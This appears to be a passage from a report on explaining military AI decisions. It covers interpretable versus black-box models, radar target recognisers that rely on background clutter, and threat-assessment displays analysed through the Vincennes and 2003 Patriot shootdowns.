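Many developers of post-hoc methods assumed that accurate models had to be opaque. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that there is typically a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and Lundberg and Lee described a tension between the two. DARPA's 2016 announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart of this trade-off.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, and points out that DARPA's chart had no scale on either axis and no data behind it. Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms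 differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

She also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. A limited dataset often allows many models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes at least one model that people can read, although finding it may take a lot of computing and expert time.

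Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they must sometimes be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula, which included race, to COMPAS and concluded that the software depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly objects that these explanations approximate a system's outputs and not its reasoning.

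The objection is strongest against LIME, which fits a second model. It applies less directly to the three-region example, because all eight scores came from the network itself. The three shares still lose detail, since they cannot reproduce all eight scores. Rudin criticises saliency maps for showing which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it, and this criticism also applies to region shares. For example, the target's 5-point contribution does not show whether the network recognised a turret or just a bright patch.

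She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If she is right, the choice London described between an accurate system and an explainable one will often not arise.

### The evidence since

For tabular data, where each column has a meaning such as speed or altitude, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. Much of it concerns additive models, which draw a separate curve for each column and add up the results:

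score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can read from each curve how much, for example, a speed of 600 knots adds. Newer versions include terms for pairs of columns. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one of these on 300 datasets in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. They then removed connected regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested the models on those regions. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black-box method that combines many decision trees. This matters for military use because the enemy may behave in ways the training data did not cover.

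The type of interpretable model makes a large difference to accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several on seven datasets, measuring accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Logistic regression, which gives each column a single weight, came within 0.04 of the black-box method XGBoost on three datasets but trailed it by more than 0.4 on three others. The paper's own interpretable neural network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and trailed it by 0.06 on the seventh.

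A model that is interpretable in principle can also be too complicated to read in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, warns that the surfaces additive models learn for pairs of columns are often too irregular for anyone to check against their knowledge of the subject. On six datasets, models with Koike's simpler surfaces were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the more complex ones.

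The case is weaker for images. Rudin reported in 2018 that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, but accuracy alone cannot show that a model uses the parts or concepts it displays. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined concept models on a standard collection of bird photographs covering 200 species. They gave simple classifiers only the human annotators' list of features for each photograph, and the best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. Reported accuracies for widely used concept models are above 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but the gap suggests that the models also use information the named concepts don't contain.

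This happens partly because developers usually give every photograph of a species the same list of concepts, even when a bird's legs are out of sight. A network can then score "black legs" by recognising the species from its head. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the image, their accuracy in identifying species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. The restricted network still used the head as evidence about the wings and tail.

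A radar developer who labelled every T-72 image "long barrel" could cause the same problem. The barrel score would come to mean "looks like a T-72", and the network might base it on the grass. An officer would see "long barrel" listed as a sensible reason, even though the score had little to do with the barrel, and correcting the score by hand might not change the label as intended.

A programme office could still adopt Rudin's weaker proposal for radar by asking suppliers to report the accuracy of their best interpretable model alongside that of the black box. The comparison would need images from places that are not in the training data, because a model can score well on MSTAR's standard test by recognising the field in the background.

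## Explaining a vehicle identification from its radar signature

A recogniser that ignores the field around a vehicle can identify it only from its echo and shadow. Both depend on the radar's position as well as on the vehicle, so an explanation that points to them is useful only to someone who knows what they should look like from that position.

### What the vehicle contributes

Most of a vehicle's echo comes from scattering centres, small areas that reflect far more energy towards the radar than the metal around them. *Intrinsic Scatterer Representation for Forward Scattering Modeling of Complex Radar Targets* (Yue and Xu, 2026) models them with six shapes. The flat plate, the cylinder and the sphere are simple surfaces. The other three return the pulse after more than one bounce. A dihedral is two plates meeting at a right angle, a trihedral is an inside corner made of three plates, and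 a top hat is a cylinder standing on a flat surface, like a round turret on a hull.

The shapes differ in how far the radar can move before the echo disappears. A flat plate works like a mirror and is bright only when the radar faces it almost squarely, while a trihedral sends the pulse back from a wide range of directions. In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, the formula for a scattering centre includes this factor:

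sin(x) / x, where x = 2πL sin(φ − φ₀) / λ

L is the length of the part, λ is the radar's wavelength, φ is the direction of the radar, and φ₀ is the direction from which the radar would face the part squarely. The factor is 1 when φ = φ₀ and first reaches zero when sin(φ − φ₀) = λ/2L. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, about that of MSTAR's radar, the echo of a one-metre edge disappears 0.9 degrees from φ₀. A trihedral has an L of zero, so its factor stays at 1. In a radar image, the edge fades over a few degrees, because the radar must combine echoes from about 3 degrees of its path to make an image as sharp as MSTAR's.

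The shadow shrinks as the radar looks down more steeply, as *Radar shadow detection in SAR images using DEM and projections* (2013) explains. Layover grows instead. A radar sorts echoes by distance, and the roof of a vehicle is closer to an aircraft than the ground beneath it, so the image shows the roof shifted towards the radar. For a vehicle 2 metres high on flat ground, the geometry gives:

| Downward angle | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
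|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of shadow | 7.5 m | 3.5 m | 2.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Shift of the roof | 0.5 m | 1.2 m | 2.0 m | 3.5 m |

Turning the vehicle changes its signature too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, trained ten networks on views from a single 60-degree sector around each of 40 civilian vehicle types. The networks identified between 15% and 29% of images taken from the other directions. The surroundings also interfere, because a building's shadow can hide part of a vehicle and layover can make a nearby tree appear on top of it.

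### Checking a highlighted radar image

Anyone can tell that the highlight in the husky photograph covers snow, but few people could tell what a highlight covers in a radar image. Fu, Xu and Jin (2019), in *Translating SAR to Optical Images for Assisted Interpretation*, point out that human vision is not adapted to how microwaves scatter. According to *SARLANG-1M* (2025), which pairs radar images with text, even labelling such images takes expert supervision. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* estimates that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell military vehicles apart in radar images.

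Part of the difficulty is the lack of detail. MSTAR's resolution is about 0.3 metres, so a tank's hull is some 23 resolution cells long and its gun barrel is narrower than one. The images also contain speckle, a grainy pattern produced when echoes from many small reflectors within a cell reinforce or cancel one another. Zhou and colleagues list speckle and geometric distortion among the reasons radar images are hard to interpret by eye. If a heat map highlights three bright dots, they could be the edge of a turret or partly an accident of speckle.

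Checking whether the highlight lies on the object, as one would with a photograph, can mislead in a radar image. A highlight on the dark patch behind a tank may be sound, because that patch is the tank's shadow and carries information about its shape. Layover can make the echo from a turret roof appear beside the hull. An analyst therefore has to work out the geometry first, and the shadow helps because it points away from the radar. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) uses shadows this way to find the direction from which a radar viewed a port.

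Hu and colleagues report ratings of several kinds of heat map for MSTAR images, on a scale from 1 to 10. Grad-CAM scored 1.0, integrated gradients 2.9, SHAP 5.7 and their own variant of SHAP 5.95. They don't say who gave the ratings. A high rating means that a map looked convincing, but it doesn't establish whether the network relied on the highlighted areas.

As another aid, Fu and colleagues trained a network to turn radar images into something like photographs. These could be useful for mapping a city, but they would be a poor basis for checking a target because the network might add a turret that the radar had not recorded.

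Expert interpreters learn by comparing radar and optical images side by side (Fu et al.). A safer aid would build on that habit by showing the new radar image next to real radar images of a T-72 and a bulldozer taken from the same angle.

### How much of the evidence is ground

Weijie Li and colleagues measured what networks rely on in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. For MSTAR images, they used Shapley's rule to divide the score for the correct type among vehicle, shadow and clutter. These are the average shares for four of their eight networks:

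| Network | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny was the most accurate of the eight and relied most on clutter. A buyer who compared only the accuracies would have chosen it.

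Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to brightness. The signal-to-clutter ratio compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

ratio in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(vehicle brightness / clutter brightness)

A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, the average ratio differs between vehicle types, and each type's average is nearly the same in the training and test images, so a network can use the ratio as a clue to the vehicle type. For the four types with the lowest ratios, the vehicle's share of A-ConvNet's score was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise tended to help the network reach the correct answer.

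To test this explanation, they brightened or dimmed the clutter so that every image had a random signal-to-clutter ratio between 11 and 14 decibels. This removed the differences in ratio between vehicle types but kept the texture of the ground. The networks then relied less on clutter, so the ratio was part of the cause. The larger networks still relied on it to some extent, probably because they had memorised its texture.

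Some of what they counted as clutter may belong to the vehicle. Their outlines came from computer models of the vehicles and did not always match the images, and a pulse that bounces between the hull and the ground can leave a bright mark at the boundary. But such mislabelling would not explain why changing the brightness of the ground made a difference.

How the images were collected may provide further clues. The MSTAR study with the language-vision model used eleven targets. According to the image files, three were imaged at Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and the rest at Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. Most of the model's errors involved two of the Redstone vehicles, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. These were also the only vehicles whose images the researchers had converted to JPEG themselves. A model that recognised the site or the compression could narrow the choice to those two without using any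 features of the vehicle, and would then have trouble telling them apart. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model* raises both possibilities but does not test them.

### Taking the vehicle away

A drawback of hiding part of an image from a trained network is that it was not trained on such images. Shaya cites a study by Belloni and colleagues in which a classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when the clutter was hidden and to 27% when the vehicle was hidden. Some of each drop may have occurred simply because the altered images were unfamiliar.

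Shaya avoided this by training a new network for each kind of image. One kind had a black square over the vehicle, and another showed only what was inside the square. The square was the same size throughout a dataset, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are often off-centre, so a further network received only the square's position, to check whether that indicated the vehicle's type. All the networks were ConvNeXt-Small models, a larger version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, and each result is an average over three runs.

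| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Position only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The middle row is more surprising, because Liu and colleagues had built ATRNet-STAR with varied scenes partly to avoid MSTAR's problem. The position of the square explains very little of the 63.3%. Shadows may explain some of it. At ATRNet-STAR's resolution, the square probably reaches no more than 6 metres from its centre, while a 2-metre vehicle seen from 15 degrees casts a 7.5-metre shadow, so some of the shadow probably falls outside it. However, a shadow's shape should still be informative in a new scene, and there the score without the vehicle fell to 6.9%, so most of the information must have come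 from the ground.

In the last row, the networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil, then tested in a factory, a city and woodland. Removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points and helped in all three places. This is the best evidence that a network trained on whole images uses the ground, because the other rows show only that the ground contains usable information. Even so, 30.8% is a poor result. The "vehicle only" square still contains a lot of ground, and trees and buildings change the vehicle's own signature.

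Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose network that can be adapted to particular tasks. Its developers had trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, although the two were about equally accurate on whole images. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Shaya concludes that it relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, perhaps because it learned the texture of terrain by filling in gaps. However, the test with the vehicle removed shows only that SARATR-X can extract more information from the background when nothing else is available.

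### Angles and missing vehicles

Shaya trained networks on all 14 possible selections of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four downward angles, always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested them at the angles left out. Accuracy fell from 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle to 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but one trained on images split between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%.

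Images from 60 degrees were the hardest, and no network trained at other angles identified more than 41.6% of them. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main scattering centres all change fastest when the radar looks down steeply, but has not tested this. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows, which change most at shallow angles.

A real reference library is likely to cover most vehicles well and a few badly. To imitate one, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and 10 types at only one, then tested it at the second angle. Each type was among the 10 in turn. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, accuracy on the 10 types was only 9.0%, and the network assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 better-covered types. Uniform guessing would have assigned 75% of the images to those 30. When the angles were 15 degrees apart, the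 uneven coverage did little harm. Accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 71.0% when every type lacked the test angle.

The well-covered types scored between 69% and 86% in these tests, so a user who tried the system only on them would see little sign of a problem. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications. But the published results count labels and don't report scores, so a rule that rejects low scores might still catch some of these errors.

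Shaya lists other limits. The main results come from one ordinary network and one foundation model, each trained in one way, and use only the brightness of the echoes. Blacking out a region changes an image even when the network has trained on such images. The angles come in steps of 15 degrees, so it is unknown how much a smaller gap would reduce performance. More training data might also make additional angles worthwhile.

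### Reasons built from physical parts

Region shares cannot distinguish a turret from any other bright patch on the vehicle. The two-stage method is meant to improve on this by using scattering centres, which it fits to the image and sorts into groups that can correspond to shapes such as dihedrals and cylinders. It then splits the network's internal features into one component per group, and a single final layer weights the components to choose a vehicle type. An analyst can see how much each group contributed to the choice.

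In *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method*, this system identified 99.96% of MSTAR's test images after training on 220 images per type, and 80.7% after training on only five per type. On six types of ship it reached 85.1%, but it identified none of the general cargo ships. The MSTAR result shows that the design reduces accuracy only slightly, but not that the components came from the vehicle, because the test images have the same background as the training images. "Dihedral" is also much less specific than "turret", since a tank has many right angles.

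The method also needs the right data. *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023) describes each scattering centre by seven numbers, including its strength, position, length and orientation, and notes that estimating them requires the phase of the echoes as well as their brightness. Liu and colleagues say many datasets contain only brightness. A unit that saves its radar images as ordinary pictures could not produce this kind of explanation afterwards.

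Some researchers let the network find the target's parts itself. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) does this for vehicles and aircraft without labels, but somebody would still have to work out what each part corresponds to. Yue and Xu start from the object's three-dimensional shape, find its scattering centres and predict how they will look from any direction. An analyst could then check which of a T-72's expected bright points appear in the image.

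The system that comes closest to explaining an identification by named parts is for aircraft. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) labels ten points, such as the nose, wing tips and engine inlets, in 2,990 satellite images and records whether the radar showed each one clearly. Recording visibility matters because an explanation needs to distinguish a vehicle with no barrel from one whose barrel is too faint to see from that angle.

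The network's average precision, a measure of how closely its points match the labelled ones, was 59.3% over a range of lenient and strict thresholds and 85.4% at a lenient one. The first figure fell to between 34.8% and 51.6% for aircraft types it had not trained on. The network also learns how the parts of an aircraft fit together, which helps it place parts that barely show on radar. This is reasonable for estimating which way an aircraft is facing, but risky as a reason for an identification, because the network may have put a wing tip where one ought to be. A display would need to mark such parts as inferred.

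### What an honest display would say

Take the invented example in which the vehicle, shadow and ground contributed 5, 1.5 and 3.5 points to the score for "T-72", while "bulldozer" had 7 points whichever regions were visible. With some further invented details, a display for the intelligence staff could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | T-72 tank 95%, D7 bulldozer 5% |
| Image | 40 minutes old, radar looking down at 30 degrees |
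| Nearest training images | 17 degrees for both types, a gap of 13 |
| Ground | Ploughed field, absent from the training data |
| Evidence for "T-72" | Vehicle 50%, ground 35%, shadow 15% |
| With the ground hidden | D7 bulldozer 73%, T-72 tank 27% |
| Parts | Turret possible; barrel too faint to see from this direction |
| Accuracy in these conditions | Unknown, no tests on this kind of ground |
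| Allegiance and intent | Outside what this software can judge |
| Advice | Refer to an analyst and obtain a second image |

The 95% is the least useful number here, because the answer changes when the ground is removed, and the network was not trained on this kind of ground. A commander with little time could receive a single sentence: "Possibly a T-72, but the identification depends on the background, and we do not know whose vehicle it is."

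Most of these entries are feasible. The angles, the age of the image and the types of ground in the training data come from records. Hiding the ground takes one more run of the network, but the software must first find the vehicle's outline. Li and colleagues already had outlines, based on models of known vehicles. The line about parts is the least certain because the evidence for named parts comes from airliners.

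Even if a second image confirms that the vehicle is a T-72, its radar signature reveals almost nothing about who owns it. A flag or letter painted on the hull hardly affects the echo, because the paint is far thinner than the radar's wavelength, and capturing a tank doesn't change its signature. For some of MSTAR's other types, a correct label doesn't establish that the vehicle is military. The ZIL-131 is a general-purpose truck, and a construction company may own a D7 bulldozer.

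Allegiance is easier to establish for ships, because many broadcast their identity by radio and researchers use those broadcasts to label radar images. If a tank broadcasts nothing, someone has to supply its allegiance from another source, such as a report on which units are in the area. The display should show that source and its date next to the allegiance entry.

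## Explaining a judgement of hostile intent from behaviour

A radar signature can give some clue to a target's intent by helping to identify its type, since a fighter is more likely to attack than an airliner. But much depends on what the target does, so software that judges intent often also uses the target's track, which is the record of its positions, speeds and headings over time. Air defenders have long had to make such judgements, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail.

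### From a track to a threat

*TEWA decision support*, a review of air defence software, explains that analysts typically assess threats by capability, the power to do damage, and intent, the will to do it. According to *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009), a target's type, speed, direction and weapons help to estimate its capability, while its heading, altitude and speed help to predict its intent. Because speed helps to estimate both, a system that scores capability and intent separately and then combines them can count speed twice.

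Each of the usual cues also has innocent causes:

| Cue | Why it suggests an attack | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Closing course | An attacker has to approach | The ship is under an air route |
| High speed | Fighters and missiles are fast | So are airliners |
| Descent | Some attackers dive at the target | The aircraft is landing |
| Off the usual route | The pilot has another purpose | Pilots do not all fly the exact centre line |
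| Fighter's radar emissions | Airliners do not carry that radar | The signal came from another aircraft |
| No valid transponder reply | An enemy lacks the codes | The transponder has failed |

A transponder is a radio that answers coded identification signals automatically. The military system is called identification friend or foe, or IFF.

### What reasons the models can give

A rule-based system applies rules that an officer can read and disagree with. Rule 1,215 in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019), for example, rates the threat as high if a very lethal type of aircraft is close, fast and low, has a high angle of attack and appears to be on a strike mission. But the designers wrote only a minimal set of rules by hand and left the software to interpolate the others, so an expert may never have considered a rule from the middle of the range. Users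 also enter a "conflict level", from 0 for peace to 1 for full-scale war, which affects how the system classifies intent. The same track can therefore get a different rating if somebody changes this setting, so the explanation needs to include it.

A Bayesian network links possible causes to the cues they produce and assigns probabilities to the links. It can show a starting probability and how much each cue changed it. It can also represent a shared cause, such as a landing, which makes an aircraft both approach and descend. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) uses a related Bayesian method to estimate the probability that an aircraft's destination is a protected area. A destination is a good reason to give because an operator can compare it with a map, but an aircraft bound for a town just beyond the area would follow much the same track.

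Learned sequence models process measurements in order and find their own patterns. An attribution method can divide such a model's score among measurements and time steps, and might show that 40% of it came from altitude changes in the last ten seconds. The officer still has to work out why those changes would indicate an attack.

Some systems mix these approaches. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) uses three learned classifiers to identify the type of aircraft from short pieces of track. A decision tree then judges intent from six numbers, which a pilot could read as reasons. Three of them summarise how dangerous the likely types are. The other three are the shares of time the target spent getting closer to the defending aircraft, pointing towards it, and flying behind it in broadly the same direction.

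The system identified the correct type, out of eight, 88% of the time, and classified intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious with 93% accuracy. All the tracks were simulated, with 500 for each type. In the simulation, a piece of track is labelled an attack if the target points towards the defending aircraft and closes on it, and the decision tree receives nearly the same information as input. The 93% is therefore weak evidence that the system can tell what a real pilot intends, because it mainly shows that the tree can recover the simulation's definition of an attack.

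The simulated airliners also fly at only 75 to 105 metres per second, while the simulated fighters fly at 50 to 390. Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988, was flying at about 197. A classifier trained on these tracks would have had no example of an airliner at that speed, which is well within the range for fighters. It might still have recognised the airliner from the strength of its radar echo, which the system also uses.

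The design shows an officer when classifiers disagree, a feature that would improve almost any display. Suppose one classifier gives 90% to "airliner" and 10% to "bomber", while another gives the reverse. The standard rule for combining such evidence makes each type 50% likely, which hides the disagreement. If airliners and bombers belong to the same predefined group, Bhutia and colleagues' rule instead gives 9% to each and 82% to "airliner or bomber, undecided".

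### One track with three cues

In an invented example, 1 track in 100 is hostile, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 99. Each cue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the cue is among hostile tracks than among harmless ones.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio of the new cue | Probability that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% |
| No valid transponder reply | 6 | 6% |
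| Closing course | 3 | 15% |
| Descent | 5 | 48% |

If the cues are independent, their ratios multiply to 90. The odds become 90 to 99, or about 48%.

A display that showed only "48% hostile" would give the officer nothing to check. With the list, the officer can see that the altitude is the reading to check again. That takes a moment, whereas a silent transponder probably won't answer a second query. If the aircraft is climbing, with a ratio of 0.5, the ratios multiply to 9 and the probability falls to about 8%.

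The cues may not be independent, though. Suppose there is an airfield behind the radar. Overall, 50% of hostile tracks are descending, against 10% of harmless ones, a ratio of 5. But 25% of the harmless aircraft that approach the radar are descending, because many are about to land. Once the officer knows that the aircraft is approaching, its descent has a ratio of only 2. The ratios then multiply to 36, and the probability is 27% instead of 48%. A list of separate ratios would look just as convincing whether or not the cues were independent, so the display has to show which cues tend to occur together.

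### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. Military aircraft used the same airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship tracked the airliner for seven minutes, then shot it down.

For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), investigators compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes:

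| Reading | Crew's reports | Ship's data at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode II, used by military aircraft | Mode III only, available to any aircraft |

The mistaken identification began with a separate IFF display. An operator had pointed it at Bandar Abbas when the track first appeared and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The display briefly showed a Mode II reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The ship's main system never attached that reply to the airliner's track, but the operator announced an F-14 and the crew came to believe it.

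The investigators could not fully explain the altitude error. One petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, and three others in the room backed up the report, though perhaps not independently. The petty officer may have misread range as altitude, or unconsciously interpreted the readings to fit the expected attack.

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the possible threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He was also directing the gun battle, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude. His air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a readout directly in front of him, but passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout.

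A very short explanation would have exposed both errors: "F-14 identification rests on one IFF reply, not matched to this track. Altitude rising." Rogers could have read it in the time he had. Wood is largely right that the disaster was a failure of teamwork, since the correct readings were on board, but the screens made that failure more likely. The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens.

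It is less clear whether Rogers would then have held fire, and the senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed. General George Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone would have decided the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that a captain relying only on the ship's system might not have fired.

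The judgement also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If the starting probability in the invented example is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 100, the three cues raise it to 97% when the aircraft is descending and 75% when it is climbing. A captain in a gun battle, with warnings of an attack that weekend, might still fire at 75%. The commander of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because it emitted no fighter radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. A display of reasons should therefore include the starting probability, because commanders can otherwise assume very different ones without noticing.

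### The Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's screen showed a symbol for a radar-seeking anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

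The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent to the airfield. Its transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, so it could interrogate the Tornado only in the encrypted Mode 4.

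The symbol showed none of this. A useful reason would have been "Descending towards us; no Mode 4 reply; Mode 1 not checked; friendly airfield on this course". From that, the crew could have seen that the missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. A minute is long enough to read it, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters. Waiting might have helped more than reading a reason, since the Ministry of Defence found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

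The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. One battery mistook it for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second battery made the same mistake seconds later. The reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", according to the official summary in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the centre ordered the launch. The article doesn't give the total time the crews had or explain why they mistook a plane for a faster missile.

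A display that listed three agreeing reports as three reasons could have made this worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 to 1. If the starting odds against a missile are 4,000 to 1 and each report has a likelihood ratio of 20, three independent reports have a combined ratio of 8,000, which makes a missile about 67% likely. If the second and third reports merely repeat the first report's error, the combined ratio stays at 20 and the probability is 0.5%. Flights are only a rough substitute for tracks, but the example shows how much the probability depends on where each report came from.

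According to the US Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were against friendly forces. The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, weak links between air defence systems, and software and displays designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control and different training. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to follow aircraft.

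### A display that lists the evidence against

After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting display, which plots each aircraft's altitude and distance over time and uses an arrow to show whether it is climbing, level or descending. Another panel lists the evidence for the current assessment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions needed to accept it, such as that the aircraft is carrying a weapon. A captain could then send a friendly aircraft to look at it.

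The design addressed weaknesses seen in earlier tests, where experienced officers had confused climbing aircraft with descending ones and kept their first assessment whatever they learned later. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that listing contrary evidence should make officers less likely to base a decision on only part of the evidence. Officers who tried early versions also wanted the raw data before deciding to engage.

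Eight expert teams each worked through two simulated missions with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the critical aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a mission, and took more of the required defensive actions on time. Voice exchanges of basic sensor data also fell. These improvements concern noticing and responding to threats, not sparing harmless aircraft. The researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the benefit may have come from clearer readings rather than the list of evidence. Officers used the list less than the quick summaries, though they rated it highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft.

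### Patterns of life

Pattern-of-life analysis compares the movements of people or vehicles with what is normal in an area. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* (2026) proposes a similar approach for drones, in which software would compare their tracks with approved routes, flag behaviour such as loitering, and estimate the chances that an operator is lost, snooping or planning an intrusion. Cars and pedestrians have no approved routes or transponders, so for them "normal" can only mean what was common in the data.

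An aircraft can move unusually for reasons unrelated to intent. The Vincennes crew thought that airliners flew exactly along the centre of their corridor, which the ship's screen showed as a single line. The corridor was 20 miles wide, and Flight 655 was inside it, 3.37 nautical miles from the centre. The flight had also left 27 minutes late. An explanation that cited its distance from the centre and its late departure to support a judgement of hostile intent would have been accurate but misleading.

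Suppose software flags a van because it stops outside a militant commander's house three nights a week. The software's explanation may correctly identify those stops as the reason for the flag. But the driver could be a courier, a relative or a baker, and an analyst can't tell which from the stops alone. Calling the pattern "hostile" means inferring the driver's intent from a correlation.

Attackers are also rare. In a hypothetical city with 100,000 vehicles, ten belong to attackers. Software that catches nine of them and wrongly flags just 1% of the other vehicles will produce about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them right. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, about 8% are right. Every one of those alerts can come with a true and sensible-looking reason. The analyst needs to know how many harmless vehicles fit the same pattern, and a display could show that number beside the reason. When only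 8% of alerts are right, there is far more doubt than it takes to require a force considering a strike to presume that a person is a civilian.

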